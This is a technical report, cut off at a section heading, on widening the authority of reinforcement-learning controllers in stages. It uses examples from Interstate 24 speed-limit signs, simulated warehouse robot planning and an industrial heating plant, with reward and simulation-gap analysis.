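# Introducing learned controllers into warehouses and transport systems in stages

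## What a learned controller is and why its authority is widened in stages

A learned controller is software that makes repeated operating decisions, such as which warehouse robot moves next or what speed limit a motorway sign shows, using a rule learned from data or simulated practice rather than written by a programmer. Operators who bring one into a running site usually widen its authority in stages. It first advises people, then acts under their supervision, and then acts alone within written limits. This report's real example is a learned controller that sets the variable speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville. For calculations, the report also uses an invented warehouse whose figures are all made up.

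Three robots in the invented warehouse are waiting at a junction that only one can cross at a time. Robot A has waited 40 seconds, B 25 and C 10. A is heading to an aisle that will stay full for another 15 seconds, while B and C have a clear way ahead.

A programmer might write the rule "whoever has waited longest goes first". Under this rule, A crosses first, stops at the mouth of the full aisle and blocks the junction behind it. The programmer can add exceptions for full aisles, then low batteries, then late lorries, but eventually the exceptions start to conflict. Even so, anyone can still read the rule and predict what it will do.

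A learned policy takes the same facts as a list of numbers, combines them using thousands of adjustable weights, and produces a score for each robot. The robot with the highest score goes. If training went well, C or B scores higher than A. The reason isn't written anywhere in the software, and an engineer who wants to know what the policy would do in an unusual situation has to run it.

In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), a policy of roughly this sort sets the priority order of simulated warehouse robots. To find out what it had learned, the researchers stopped the simulation at planning steps 0, 30 and 100, drew 100 priority orders from the learned method and 100 from the same planner without learning, and averaged each robot's priority. They interpreted the resulting heat maps as showing that the policy recognises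 likely bottlenecks and deals with them early, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. That may well be right, but it is an interpretation of a few moments in a simulation, and engineers usually can't get much closer than this to reading a learned rule.

### Learning by trial and error

The weights usually come from reinforcement learning. At each decision, the controller receives an observation, the set of measurements available to it, which rarely captures the full state of the site. It then picks one of its permitted actions. The simulator or the site moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward over time.

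To see why the words "over time" matter, suppose the reward for each five-second step is minus the number of robots standing still at the junction. The two choices then play out as follows, with B crossing before C in the first case and before A in the second.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −11 |
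| C goes first | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

In the first step the choices look equally good. The difference appears only later, when A is stuck across the junction. Reinforcement learning therefore judges an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it, normally with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ for the second and so on, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, sending A first scores about −9.2 and sending C first scores about −3.7.

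An untrained policy chooses more or less at random. The training program lets it run, records which actions preceded high or low totals, and shifts the weights so that the better actions become more likely. It repeats this process, often millions of times. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025), the method's key advantage is that it learns from experience, without anyone supplying the right answers or defining a model in advance.

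Engineers normally do the trial and error in simulation. The invented warehouse makes one junction decision every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, so ten million practice decisions would take about 579 days on the real floor. For much of that time, the policy would be making bad choices among real robots, orders and people. A simulator that runs 500 times faster than the floor gets through the same practice in a little over a day, and its collisions cause no damage or injuries.

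Training in a simulator produces a policy that suits the simulator. The real site differs in ways that may be small but still matter. Robots brake later on a dusty floor, position reports arrive late, and people step into aisles. If the policy earned its high score by sending robots through half-second gaps, it will cause stoppages wherever the real gaps vary. Training makes this worse than ordinary modelling error because it optimises for reward, and so tends to exploit any simulator mistakes that increase the reward. The site also changes after training ends, when someone moves a rack or takes on a customer with heavier goods. Farooq and Iqbal list real-world deployment among the difficulties common to the whole field. For one of their areas, managing electricity demand, they list closing the gap between simulation and experiment as work still to be done.

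The main reason for staging is that a good score in simulation cannot settle how the controller will behave on the site. The missing evidence can only come from the site, where mistakes cost money or hurt someone. By giving the controller a little authority at a time, the operator collects that evidence while each mistake is still easy to catch. Staging also delays the benefits, because people go on doing the work in the meantime. And evidence from one stage applies only partly to the next. For example, a dispatcher who quietly ignores bad recommendations produces better results than the controller would have produced alone.

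### Where the controller sits

A learned controller runs only one layer of an operation. In the invented warehouse, an order system at the top records what customers bought and when each lorry leaves. Below it, a warehouse management system keeps the stock records and releases work to the floor. The learned controller takes the released work and decides every few seconds which robot goes where. Below that, a controller on each machine turns an instruction such as "cross the junction" into motor commands many times a second. At the bottom are safety circuits, such as emergency-stop buttons and the scanners that halt a robot when a person steps in front of it. These should work whatever the layers above them command.

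Transport has similar layers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes air traffic management as having strategic planners who work years to months ahead, other staff who work days to hours ahead, and air traffic controllers who handle the flights themselves. People at every level have final responsibility for safety.

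The controller's position between other systems affects how its results should be interpreted. Errors in the systems above it affect its performance. If the stock record lists a box that is not on the shelf, even a perfect policy will send a robot for nothing, and a careless evaluator will blame the policy. The systems below it protect against only some kinds of failure. An emergency stop can prevent a collision, but it won't intervene when a policy safely sends forty robots to the wrong end of the building for an hour.

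### The stages, by three questions

Before the controller gets any authority, engineers can feed it live data and record its decisions without carrying them out. This is called shadow running, or open-loop testing in some papers. The advisory stage, supervised execution and bounded autonomy then follow. The stages are easiest to tell apart by who decides, who carries out the action and who notices an error.

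| | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | People or the existing software, as before | People or the existing equipment, as before | Engineers, when they study the record |
| Advisory stage | A person, who sees the controller's recommendation | The person | The person, before anything moves |
| Supervised execution | The controller, sometimes subject to a person's approval | The equipment, on the controller's command | A person who approves each command, or who watches and can stop it |
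| Bounded autonomy | The controller, inside its operating envelope | The equipment, on the controller's command | Automatic checks, which call people to exceptions, and people who review the results later |

The operating envelope in the last row is the written set of conditions and limits within which the controller may act, such as particular aisles, a set number of robots and a maximum number of orders an hour.

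In the advisory stage, a bad decision has no effect unless a person acts on it. Once a person only watches, the decision takes effect unless that person notices the problem and reacts in time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, and describes leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach. The supervisor of a learned controller has much the same job. For long stretches nothing needs doing, and then the software badly handles a rare case that the supervisor has had little recent practice in handling.

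These stages come from practice, not from a standard, and real projects skip or merge some of them. Google's data-centre cooling system, which first recommended settings and later applied them itself, is one of the clearer examples of the sequence.

The speed of the decisions often determines whether a person can review each one. A person who needed five seconds to approve each crossing at the invented junction would spend all 24 hours of the day on 17,280 approvals, so case-by-case advice is unworkable there. The operator could instead have the controller advise on slower decisions, such as how many robots to assign to each zone every quarter of an hour, or go directly from shadow running to execution with a person watching. In air traffic flow management, by contrast, Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that some of the planning happens up to seven days before the flights, which gives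 people ample time to review the software's recommendations.

Some tools don't fit neatly into any of the rows. One is GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. It presents evidence for and against a range of options instead of recommending one, which is meant to guard against both over-reliance and under-reliance on the software. GridOptions is advisory in that people decide and act, but without a single recommendation, it is hard to calculate how often they follow its advice.

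### Levels of automation, and what one number hides

The idea that automation comes in degrees is older than learned controllers. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which designers could use to assign each task to one or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) instead proposed a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 a person does the whole task, and at level 10 the machine does it without help. In between, the computer may offer options, recommend one, act once a person approves, or act unless a person objects in time.

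*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and the book replies that it was never intended to in the original report. The same caution applies to stages of deployment. A scale lists the available arrangements, but it does not imply that a system should start at the lowest level and move up, or specify what evidence would justify a move.

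Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four, one for each kind of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them, which is why choosing what to automate needs care.

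Metros have the best-established scale of automation in transport. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, issued the first edition of its standard for urban train control in 2006 (IEC, *Railway applications*, 2014). The current edition, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers grades of automation from GoA1, non-automated operation, to GoA4, unattended operation. According to *The partner you can trust to build your automated metro* (2023), a brochure by the engineering firm SYSTRA, the driver at GoA1 handles traction, brakes and doors, with automatic protection in the background. At GoA2 traction and braking are automatic, but the driver still closes the doors. Onboard staff close them at GoA3, and the system closes them at GoA4.

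A metro line does not have to go through the grades in order. *Brownfield metro automations*, a paper from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), treats GoA4 as a fairly obvious choice for a new line and a much harder one for an existing line, though operators are choosing it for a growing number of existing lines. A line's grade also does not show that the line is safe, because the IEC standard ties the required functions to the grade but leaves the safety level of each function to a risk analysis of that line.

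The metro grades also show how a single number can mislead. A GoA2 train automates execution, with software driving and braking while a person looks along the platform and decides when to close the doors. A warehouse controller in the advisory stage automates the decision instead, and a person carries it out. The two fail differently, even though both could be placed in the middle of a ten-level scale. On the train, the operator has to worry about equipment that malfunctions, while the worry in the warehouse is that people will faithfully carry out a poor decision.

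The single scale tends to overstate human control in the warehouse in particular, because people still operate the equipment. Suppose the dispatcher in the invented warehouse follows 98 of every 100 recommendations. If she checks each one and agrees, she is still making the choices. If she clicks "accept" without looking, the controller makes nearly all of them, and the site is close to autonomous without any of the checks that bounded autonomy would require. The stage name is the same in both cases, and so is the adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow. To tell the cases apart, the operator has to find out what the dispatcher does when a recommendation is wrong.

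## Specifying what the controller sees, what it may do and what it is rewarded for

Before training starts, the operator should write down what the controller is supposed to do, because otherwise nobody can judge whether a recommendation is wrong. This specification names the decision being handed over, the signals available when that decision must be made, the actions the controller may take, the reward, and the rules that must hold regardless of the reward. Changing the signals or actions later usually means retraining the policy.

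A good decision to hand to a learned controller comes up often, is easy to undo and has a result that someone can measure soon afterwards. Frequent decisions produce evidence faster. The invented warehouse assigns robots to jobs 12,000 times a day, so a fault that affects one assignment in a thousand turns up about twelve times a day. A decision that managers make once a quarter, such as where to put the racks, would take 250 years to produce a thousand cases.

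Speed-limit decisions on Interstate 24 are frequent and easy to undo, but their results are hard to measure. Each of the 67 signs gets a new decision every 30 seconds, about 193,000 a day in total, and the next decision can correct a bad one. The signs are meant largely to prevent crashes, which are rare. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 42 a month that visibly disrupted traffic in the year before the signs came on. At the signs' present pace, that would be one crash for every 140,000 decisions, which is very little for a policy to learn from. The designers therefore had to reward something more common and hope that it goes along with fewer crashes.

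### The signals and actions on Interstate 24

*MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design, which went live in March 2024. All 67 signs use the same policy, with the same weights, but each applies it to its own inputs. A sign receives five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy at its own sensor, the same two measurements from the next sensor upstream, and the speed limit its downstream neighbour has just set. Occupancy is the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor, so it rises as traffic gets denser. Starting at the downstream end, each sign in turn sets its limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

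Sharing one policy makes the system easy to extend. Zhang and colleagues trained it with eight signs on seven simulated miles, then tested it without retraining with 34 signs on 17 simulated miles. But the five numbers the policy receives don't include the sign's location, so it can't learn that one bend is more dangerous than the others or that the legal maximum is lower there.

Local observations can come from ordinary roadside radar, and no sign depends on a sensor miles away. However, they cover only a short stretch of road. Knowing the neighbouring sign's limit partly makes up for this. US rules allow limits to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach a slowdown, so a 30 mph limit at a jam leads to limits of 40, 50, 60 and 70 at the signs behind it. With signs half a mile apart, the warning extends about two miles. Signs farther back get no information about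 the jam.

Adding more signals wouldn't necessarily help. An earlier version of the design also used traffic volume, but Zhang and colleagues removed it after finding that it added little useful information and might mislead the policy. This is probably because few vehicles pass a sensor when the road is empty or when traffic is at a standstill, so a low count doesn't distinguish between the two.

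The short list of actions restricts the mistakes the policy can make and produces limits that drivers recognise, but it also rules out some useful responses. For example, the signs have to show the same limit across all lanes even when only one lane has slowed.

### What the signs are rewarded for

The reward at each sign is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r = 0.2\,r_a + 0.3\,r_s + 0.5\,r_m$$

The adaptability term, $r_a$, is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30, and zero otherwise. The safety term, $r_s$, pays a bonus when a sign makes the expected step up from its downstream neighbour, such as 50 behind a 40. If the sign is more than 10 mph above its neighbour, the term becomes −2 for every 10 mph of difference. The mobility term, $r_m$, rises with the measured traffic speed $v$, capped at 70 mph:

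$$r_m = \frac{e^{v/70}-1}{e-1}$$

It runs from 0 in stationary traffic to 1 at 70 mph. Mobility does not matter most, even though it has the largest weight. Suppose traffic at a sign is moving at 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30.

| Limit posted | Adaptability, weighted | Safety, weighted | Mobility, weighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40 mph | −2.0 | 0 | 0.16 | −1.84 |
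| 70 mph | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.16 | −4.24 |

Mobility contributes at most 0.5, while a single wrong speed limit in a jam incurs a penalty of at least 2. Reviewers should therefore work through typical situations like this one, because the effect of each weight depends on the size of the term it multiplies. The weights here came from a search for the values that performed best in simulation, and the agency that runs the road might rank the three aims differently.

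The mobility term also rewards traffic speed regardless of its cause, so a sign on an empty road at night receives nearly the full amount without doing anything. The simulator used in training assumed that only 5% of drivers complied with the signs, so what a sign displayed often had little effect on the speed that determined its reward.

The reward measures safety by how smoothly the speed limits step down, not by crashes, on the theory that drivers who get a gradual warning brake less sharply. In a simulated test with two bottlenecks, the policy cut the measure of sudden speed differences along the road by 58% compared with no control. The longest queue was 25% longer than with no control, compared with 50% longer under the fixed rules then in use on the road. Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer crashes could recover some of the time lost to longer queues, but their simulation didn't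 test this.

Some requirements are too important to leave to a reward, because a penalty only makes a forbidden action unattractive on average. In a test where every driver complied, the trained policy still broke the 10 mph rule about twice per three-hour run, despite the penalty for steep steps between signs. Adding a filter that removes the forbidden limits before the policy chooses stopped the violations and barely changed the other results. A specification should therefore list such rules separately, so that masks and guards outside the policy can enforce them.

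### Giving the policy less to decide

The choice of permitted actions also determines how much damage a bad policy can do. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, researchers from MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic let the learned part decide very little. Their policy puts the robots in order of priority, and a conventional planner computes the paths. The planner looks 20 time steps ahead and replans every five, as follows:

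1. The policy receives each robot's shortest path to its coming goals and proposes five priority orders.
2. For each order, the planner finds a path for the top robot as if it were alone, then a path for the next robot that avoids the first, and so on down the list.
3. The planner scores the five results, with a heavy penalty for every robot left without a path, and keeps the best.
4. If any robots still lack a path, a repair step makes robots wait wherever they would otherwise collide.
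5. The robots move five steps, and the process starts again.

A bad policy can't cause a collision under this arrangement, at least on the simulated grid, where robots move one square at a time and never skid. It can still bring the robots to a standstill, because the repair step prevents collisions but doesn't guarantee progress. Repair is often needed. In the most crowded setting, the initial plan was unworkable at 97% of planning steps, even with the learned order.

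MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* reports a gain in throughput of about 25% over other methods. That figure compares learned priorities only with random priorities in the same planner. It averages gains that range from 3% to 80% across very different conditions and tend to be larger on crowded floors. The next table shows tasks completed per robot in simulated runs of 800 steps, with the learned and random methods each trying five priority orders each time. The last column gives the best result from four established planners that the researchers also tested.

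| Simulated layout | Robots | Learned order | Random order | Best established planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style | 80 | 31.80 | 30.85 | 29.70 |
| Amazon-style | 100 | 28.84 | 25.92 | 26.60 |
| Amazon-style | 120 | 25.56 | 21.74 | 23.59 |
| Symbotic-style | 80 | 18.38 | 16.51 | 20.83 |
| Symbotic-style | 100 | 15.38 | 11.39 | 14.04 |
| Symbotic-style | 120 | 11.31 | 8.21 | 10.05 |

With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style layout, an established planner completed 13% more tasks than the learned method. Elsewhere the learned method did better, usually by less than 25%. With 100 robots on the Symbotic-style layout, a simple rule giving priority to the robot with the farthest to go resulted in 14.01 tasks per robot. Its improvement over random ordering was about two-thirds of the learned method's. On the Amazon-style layout the same rule did worse than random ordering, so nobody could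 have relied on it without testing.

Operators can choose how many robots to run, so the most useful comparison is between methods that each use their best number of robots and planning distance. In that comparison, the learned method beat the runner-up by about 6% on the Amazon-style layout and 4% on the Symbotic-style one. Han Zheng, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that even 2 or 3% can have a huge impact in a giant warehouse. But all of these results come from simulation, Symbotic helped fund the research, and MIT News describes the system as still far from real-world deployment.

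### A specification for the invented warehouse

From here on, the invented warehouse has 60 robots and 8 picking stations, where people take goods out of the containers that robots bring. Picking runs for 20 hours a day, and the robots spend the other four restocking and charging, so the junction in the earlier example stays busy round the clock. The controller makes 600 assignments an hour, each sending a free robot to collect a container and carry it to the station that needs it. The average trip takes six minutes, and each station receives 75 containers an hour.

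| Part of the specification | Invented warehouse |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which waiting job a free robot takes next, about once every six seconds |
| Signal: robot positions | One second old, accurate to half a metre |
| Signal: battery charge | Up to 30 seconds old, accurate to three percentage points |
| Signal: robots queueing at or heading for each station | Two seconds old, sometimes wrong by one robot |
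| Signal: waiting jobs, with age, station and lorry | Five seconds old, with one stock record in 200 wrong |
| Not available | Whether a picker has stepped away; spills and fallen boxes that nobody has reported |
| Permitted actions | Take any of the 40 longest-waiting jobs, or hold the robot for up to 30 seconds |
| Reward | +1 for each container delivered; −0.01 for each minute that a job waits beyond 30 minutes |
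| Rules outside the reward | Assign every job within 45 minutes; give no job to a robot with less than 20% charge; send no robot into a closed aisle |

The delays and errors belong in the table because the simulator has to reproduce them. The row for missing signals is easy to forget because those signals have no data feed, but engineers can use it to identify bad results that they shouldn't expect more training to fix.

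The list of 40 jobs limits what the controller may do, much as the priority orders do in the MIT and Symbotic design. Whenever the controller picks a job, at most 39 older ones are waiting. It can reorder the work to save travel, but it can't put off an awkward job forever.

### Hidden state

Some of the information that determines how an action turns out never reaches the controller. In the invented warehouse, three robots waiting at a station usually means a delay of about two minutes, but it might mean twelve if the picker has gone to fetch tape. The controller receives the same numbers in both cases, so it makes the same choice. The logs then show nearly identical observations and the same action, followed by very different results. Retraining on the same signals won't enable the controller to distinguish the two cases, but adding a signal might. Here, a sensor that detects whether the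 picker is at the station would be enough.

Hidden state can also distort the evaluation if the evaluator uses the controller's own sensors. On Interstate 24, Zhang and colleagues measured how often drivers who were about to fall below 30 mph had just passed a sign showing 30. The figure was 98.0% using data from the roadside radar that feeds the controller. For the same sign decisions, it was 88.6% using data from a separate system of 276 cameras, which covers about four miles of the road in much finer detail. The radar units stand roughly 0.3 miles apart and report averages, so they can miss a short patch of slow traffic, and an evaluation that uses their data will miss it too.

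False alarms also looked worse when measured by radar, at 8.0% of warnings compared with 1.6% by camera, probably because some warnings that seemed false were about slow traffic the radar had missed. The radar figures come from an approximate method, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Even so, the problem would never have shown up in a controller's own log, and finding it required a second instrument on at least part of the site.

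### Stale data

A correct measurement can arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a network fault in the invented warehouse delays the count of robots heading for each station by a minute. The controller makes ten assignments in that minute using the same old count. If the count for station 3 is low, the controller may send many of the ten robots there. By the time the count updates, station 3 has a long queue, and the controller sends the next batch elsewhere. In the logs, queues swing from one station to another while total demand stays steady.

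Engineers need to know both when the sensor took each measurement and when the controller used it, or they can't tell whether late data or a bad policy caused a problem. One remedy for late data is to give the controller its own recent assignments as a signal, since those are available without waiting for a sensor. The Interstate 24 signs do something similar when they pass their choices upstream.

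Smoothing makes data stale too. The Interstate 24 software averages the radar readings over 90 seconds to reduce noise. If traffic suddenly drops from 60 to 20 mph, a simple 90-second average shows 47 mph after half a minute and 33 after a minute. The policy learned to treat 35 mph or less as congestion, so it would not get a congested reading until about a minute after the drop. A shorter window would shorten this delay but let in more noise, and the signs might flicker between limits.

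When Zhang and colleagues replayed the same policy on camera data, without retraining, correct warnings rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. So nearly half of the missed warnings were due to the original signals. The replay can't show how much of that was due to stale data, because the camera data were finer in space as well as in time. Giving each lane its own limit raised correct warnings further, to 96.1%, but doubled false warnings from 0.8% to 1.6%.

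Signals can also change between design and use. In training, the speed limit signs received new data every minute. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the road's sensors ended up sending data every 30 seconds as the system evolved. The policy had not been trained on data that frequent. If the specification records the data rate, someone will at least notice the change and can test its effect.

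### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

Suppose the invented warehouse had used a simpler specification, in which the controller earns one point per delivery and chooses freely among all waiting jobs. A trip to station 8, at the far end of the building, takes 8.8 minutes, while a trip to any other station takes 5.6. If the controller never picks jobs for station 8, the 60 robots deliver 643 containers an hour instead of 600, and the reward rises by 7%.

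The gain can't last. If each station starts with 25 jobs waiting, the seven nearer stations run out after about an hour and a half. By then station 8 is owed about 136 containers. But if each practice run in the simulator lasts only an hour, training never reaches that point, and ignoring station 8 looks like a good policy.

Most of the usual figures would improve as well, including total deliveries and deliveries per robot. The average waiting time of delivered jobs may even fall, since it excludes jobs that are never delivered. The fault shows in the logs of deliveries at the worst-served station and of the age of the oldest waiting job.

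The penalty for late jobs in the full specification helps less than one might expect. Ignoring station 8 earns the controller about 43 extra points an hour, and each overdue job deducts 0.6 points an hour. The penalty therefore outweighs the extra deliveries only once about 71 jobs are overdue, a little over an hour after the controller abandons the station. A larger penalty would shorten this time but still allow the controller to abandon the station, which the 45-minute rule and the list of 40 jobs do not.

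Real rewards have similar gaps. The MIT and Symbotic team wanted to maximise completed tasks, but their reward doesn't count them:

$$R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i + 1000\,c_i + 1000\,s_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots and $d_i$ is robot $i$'s average distance from its upcoming goals. The term $c_i$ is 1 if the robot will wait for all of the next five steps, and $s_i$ is 1 if the planner can't find it a path. When the researchers retrained the policy with either penalty removed, it completed fewer tasks on the crowded Symbotic-style layout.

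The distance term also favours a robot that stays one square short of its goal, because arriving brings a new goal that is usually farther away. The policy has little chance to exploit this, since it only sets priorities and the planner always steers robots towards their goals. If the policy had moved the robots directly, the same reward could have been much worse. A reward therefore has to be checked against the actions the policy can take, and checked again if the operator allows more.

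Documented cases of a misspecified reward in a working warehouse or transport system seem scarce, though operators have little reason to publicise them. The closest example on Interstate 24 is an error in the permitted actions. The shared policy can select 70 mph at every sign, but six westbound signs near Nashville have a lower legal maximum. (The 2024 paper reports four more eastbound, and the 2025 paper reports six.) Whenever traffic is light, the policy selects 70 at these signs and a safety guard reduces it to the legal maximum.

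This was a deliberate simplification, and the guard keeps the displayed limits legal. From March to September 2024, the guard for maximum limits changed 16.1% of all westbound decisions. All of those changes were at the six signs, where it changed about nine in ten decisions. Excluding those signs, the policy's choice stood 98.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the whole westbound side. Override rates for each sign therefore show where the specification doesn't fit, whereas a single rate for the whole road would suggest a policy that is often slightly wrong. The guard also acts after all the signs have chosen, so a sign just upstream of the six may receive 70 as its neighbour's choice while the neighbour displays a lower limit to drivers.

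## Training in a digital twin that includes disruptions

Once the specification is written, engineers need a simulator to train the policy in. Many published results come from generic simulators, which represent a type of site rather than a real one. Bhattathiri, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation Analysis of a Reinforcement-Learning-Based Warehouse Dispatching Method*, trained a policy to assign jobs to robots in a small simulated warehouse. Their software picks each job's location at random from 49 places, every robot travels at one foot per second, and every loading stop takes 20 seconds. This simulator is detailed enough to compare dispatching methods, but it can't predict how any of them would perform in a particular building.

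A digital twin is a simulation of a particular site, calibrated to that site's data and kept up to date. A detailed 3D model that still shows last year's racks is not a digital twin. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), a paper on a widely used robotics simulator, describes how sensors and data keep the virtual and physical versions in sync. How closely the twin must track the site depends on the job. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), cameras update the twin of a robot arm's workspace in real time, and training resumes if the current policy fails in the twin after something has moved. A warehouse twin usually needs updating only when someone changes the layout, the robots or the mix of goods.

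### From floor plan to tested policy

The work has five steps, and a failure at any of them can send the engineers back to an earlier one.

1. **Build the twin.** For the invented warehouse, it needs the floor plan, the 60 robots, the eight stations, and the data delays and errors listed in the specification. It also needs the existing dispatch software, so that engineers can replay past days.
2. **Calibrate it.** Engineers adjust the values that nobody can look up, such as how much robots slow down in a crowded aisle, until simulated days resemble recorded ones.
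3. **Test it against held-out data.** These are recorded days that played no part in the calibration.
4. **Train the policy**, with disruptions included.
5. **Test the policy** on scenarios kept out of training.

Engineers should test the twin by comparing whole distributions, not just averages, with those from the real site. Suppose trips average six minutes in both, but one real trip in twenty takes more than 11 minutes and almost no simulated trip does. The policy would then train with almost no long delays. Engineers should also compare patterns over time, because a real queue at 10:00 is usually still there at 10:02, and a twin can have the right mix of long and short queues but clear them too quickly.

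The most useful test of the twin is whether it predicts the effect of a known change. Suppose ten of the invented warehouse's robots were out for maintenance one day. A twin that gives every trip the usual six minutes predicts 500 deliveries an hour. In the warehouse, the other 50 robots got in each other's way less, so trips took 5.7 minutes and the site made 526 deliveries an hour. This twin could reproduce every normal day and still miss the effect of crowding, which a new dispatch policy will change.

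Sometimes a twin only has to rank situations correctly by difficulty. *TwinRL* (2026) compares a robot's success at inserting a block from the same starting positions in the twin and in reality. The success rates could differ, but largely the same positions were easy or difficult in both. That's good enough for deciding where the robot needs more practice, but not for a requirement such as "assign every job within 45 minutes", which depends on the actual numbers.

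### A heating plant where the gains disappeared

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares the same two controllers in simulation and on real equipment, which few studies do. The plant heats a research factory with a boiler, a heat store, and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity. One controller follows fixed rules. The other learned in a simulation calibrated to plant data and makes a decision every three minutes.

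In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. But several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which the researchers interpret as a sign of remaining model or measurement errors. A two-day total can also be accurate even if the simulation gets the timing within those days wrong.

| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant, 3 days: learned |
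|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh (lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C (lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % (higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| System wear, as running time in hours (higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh (lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
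| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18%. On the real plant, it cost about 4% more than the rule-based controller, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It kept only a small advantage in emissions.

The simulation correctly predicted the rules' temperature shortfall of 1.1°C and was badly wrong only about the learned controller's. That controller ran the plant unusually, keeping the heat store active all the time, often switching between charging and discharging, and never using the second heat and power unit. The simulation may have been most accurate for the plant's usual way of running, though the study doesn't test this explanation. If so, a twin's match with records of the old controller is little evidence that it will be accurate for a policy that acts very differently.

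The real-plant comparison is weaker in one respect, because the two controllers may not have started from the same state, as they did in simulation. The researchers could control the demand for heat but not the initial temperatures in the stores. A controller that starts with a hot store can deliver some heat without burning gas. Over 90 days this would hardly matter, but over three days, stored heat equal to 4% of demand would be enough to explain the difference in cost. Lademann and colleagues divide costs and emissions by energy to make the runs more comparable, but they don't correct the reward totals, which are therefore the least reliable rows to compare. It would take a much larger difference in starting conditions to explain the tripled temperature shortfall, though three days is still a short trial.

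### How the Interstate 24 policy trained

Zhang and colleagues trained the speed limit policy on a simple traffic problem. They placed eight signs upstream of a busy on-ramp, on seven simulated miles of the four-lane westbound road. Each run covered two hours. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the main road, enough to cause a jam where the ramp joins. In the second, half as many arrived and the jam cleared. The policy therefore practised with free-flowing traffic, congestion, and the changes between them. They chose eight signs by trial and error, as a compromise between training results and computing time.

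Zhang and colleagues set driver compliance at only 5% because they expected it to be low on the real road. Effective compliance could be much higher, since a driver who keeps to the limit also holds up the cars behind. They tested the longer stretch, with 34 signs over 17 miles, in three scenarios that included several bottlenecks and different compliance rates. *MARVEL*'s main reported gains come from simulation, where it improved safety by 63.4% over no control and mobility by 58.6% over the rules then in use.

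These tests differed from training mostly in the amount and location of ordinary congestion. The 2024 paper doesn't describe crashes, closed lanes or failed sensors in the training scenario.

That paper also measures how much the simulation differed from the real road, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average amount by which one set of measurements has to shift to match another. For a single quantity, one can sort both sets, pair the values in order and average the gaps. For example, the distance between speeds of 20, 40 and 60 mph and speeds of 30, 40 and 65 mph is 5 mph. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak hour on each of ten real days, then calculated the distance between every pair of these 20 sets.

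The simulation runs were very similar to one another, while the real days varied more. The simulated runs differed from the real days more than the runs differed from each other or the days did. So the policy ran in conditions on the road that its simulator had not reproduced.

Zhang and colleagues call the policy robust to this mismatch because the safety guards rarely changed its decisions. But on westbound signs with the usual maximum, the policy's choice stood 98.4% of the time across all hours and 93.1% in the peak hour, when the real observations were made. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the figure fell to 86.6%. A decision that passes the guards is legal and fairly close to the traffic speed, but another limit might still have been better. The distance also compares only what the policy observes, not whether real drivers respond to the signs as simulated drivers do.

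### Varying the simulation and adding disruptions

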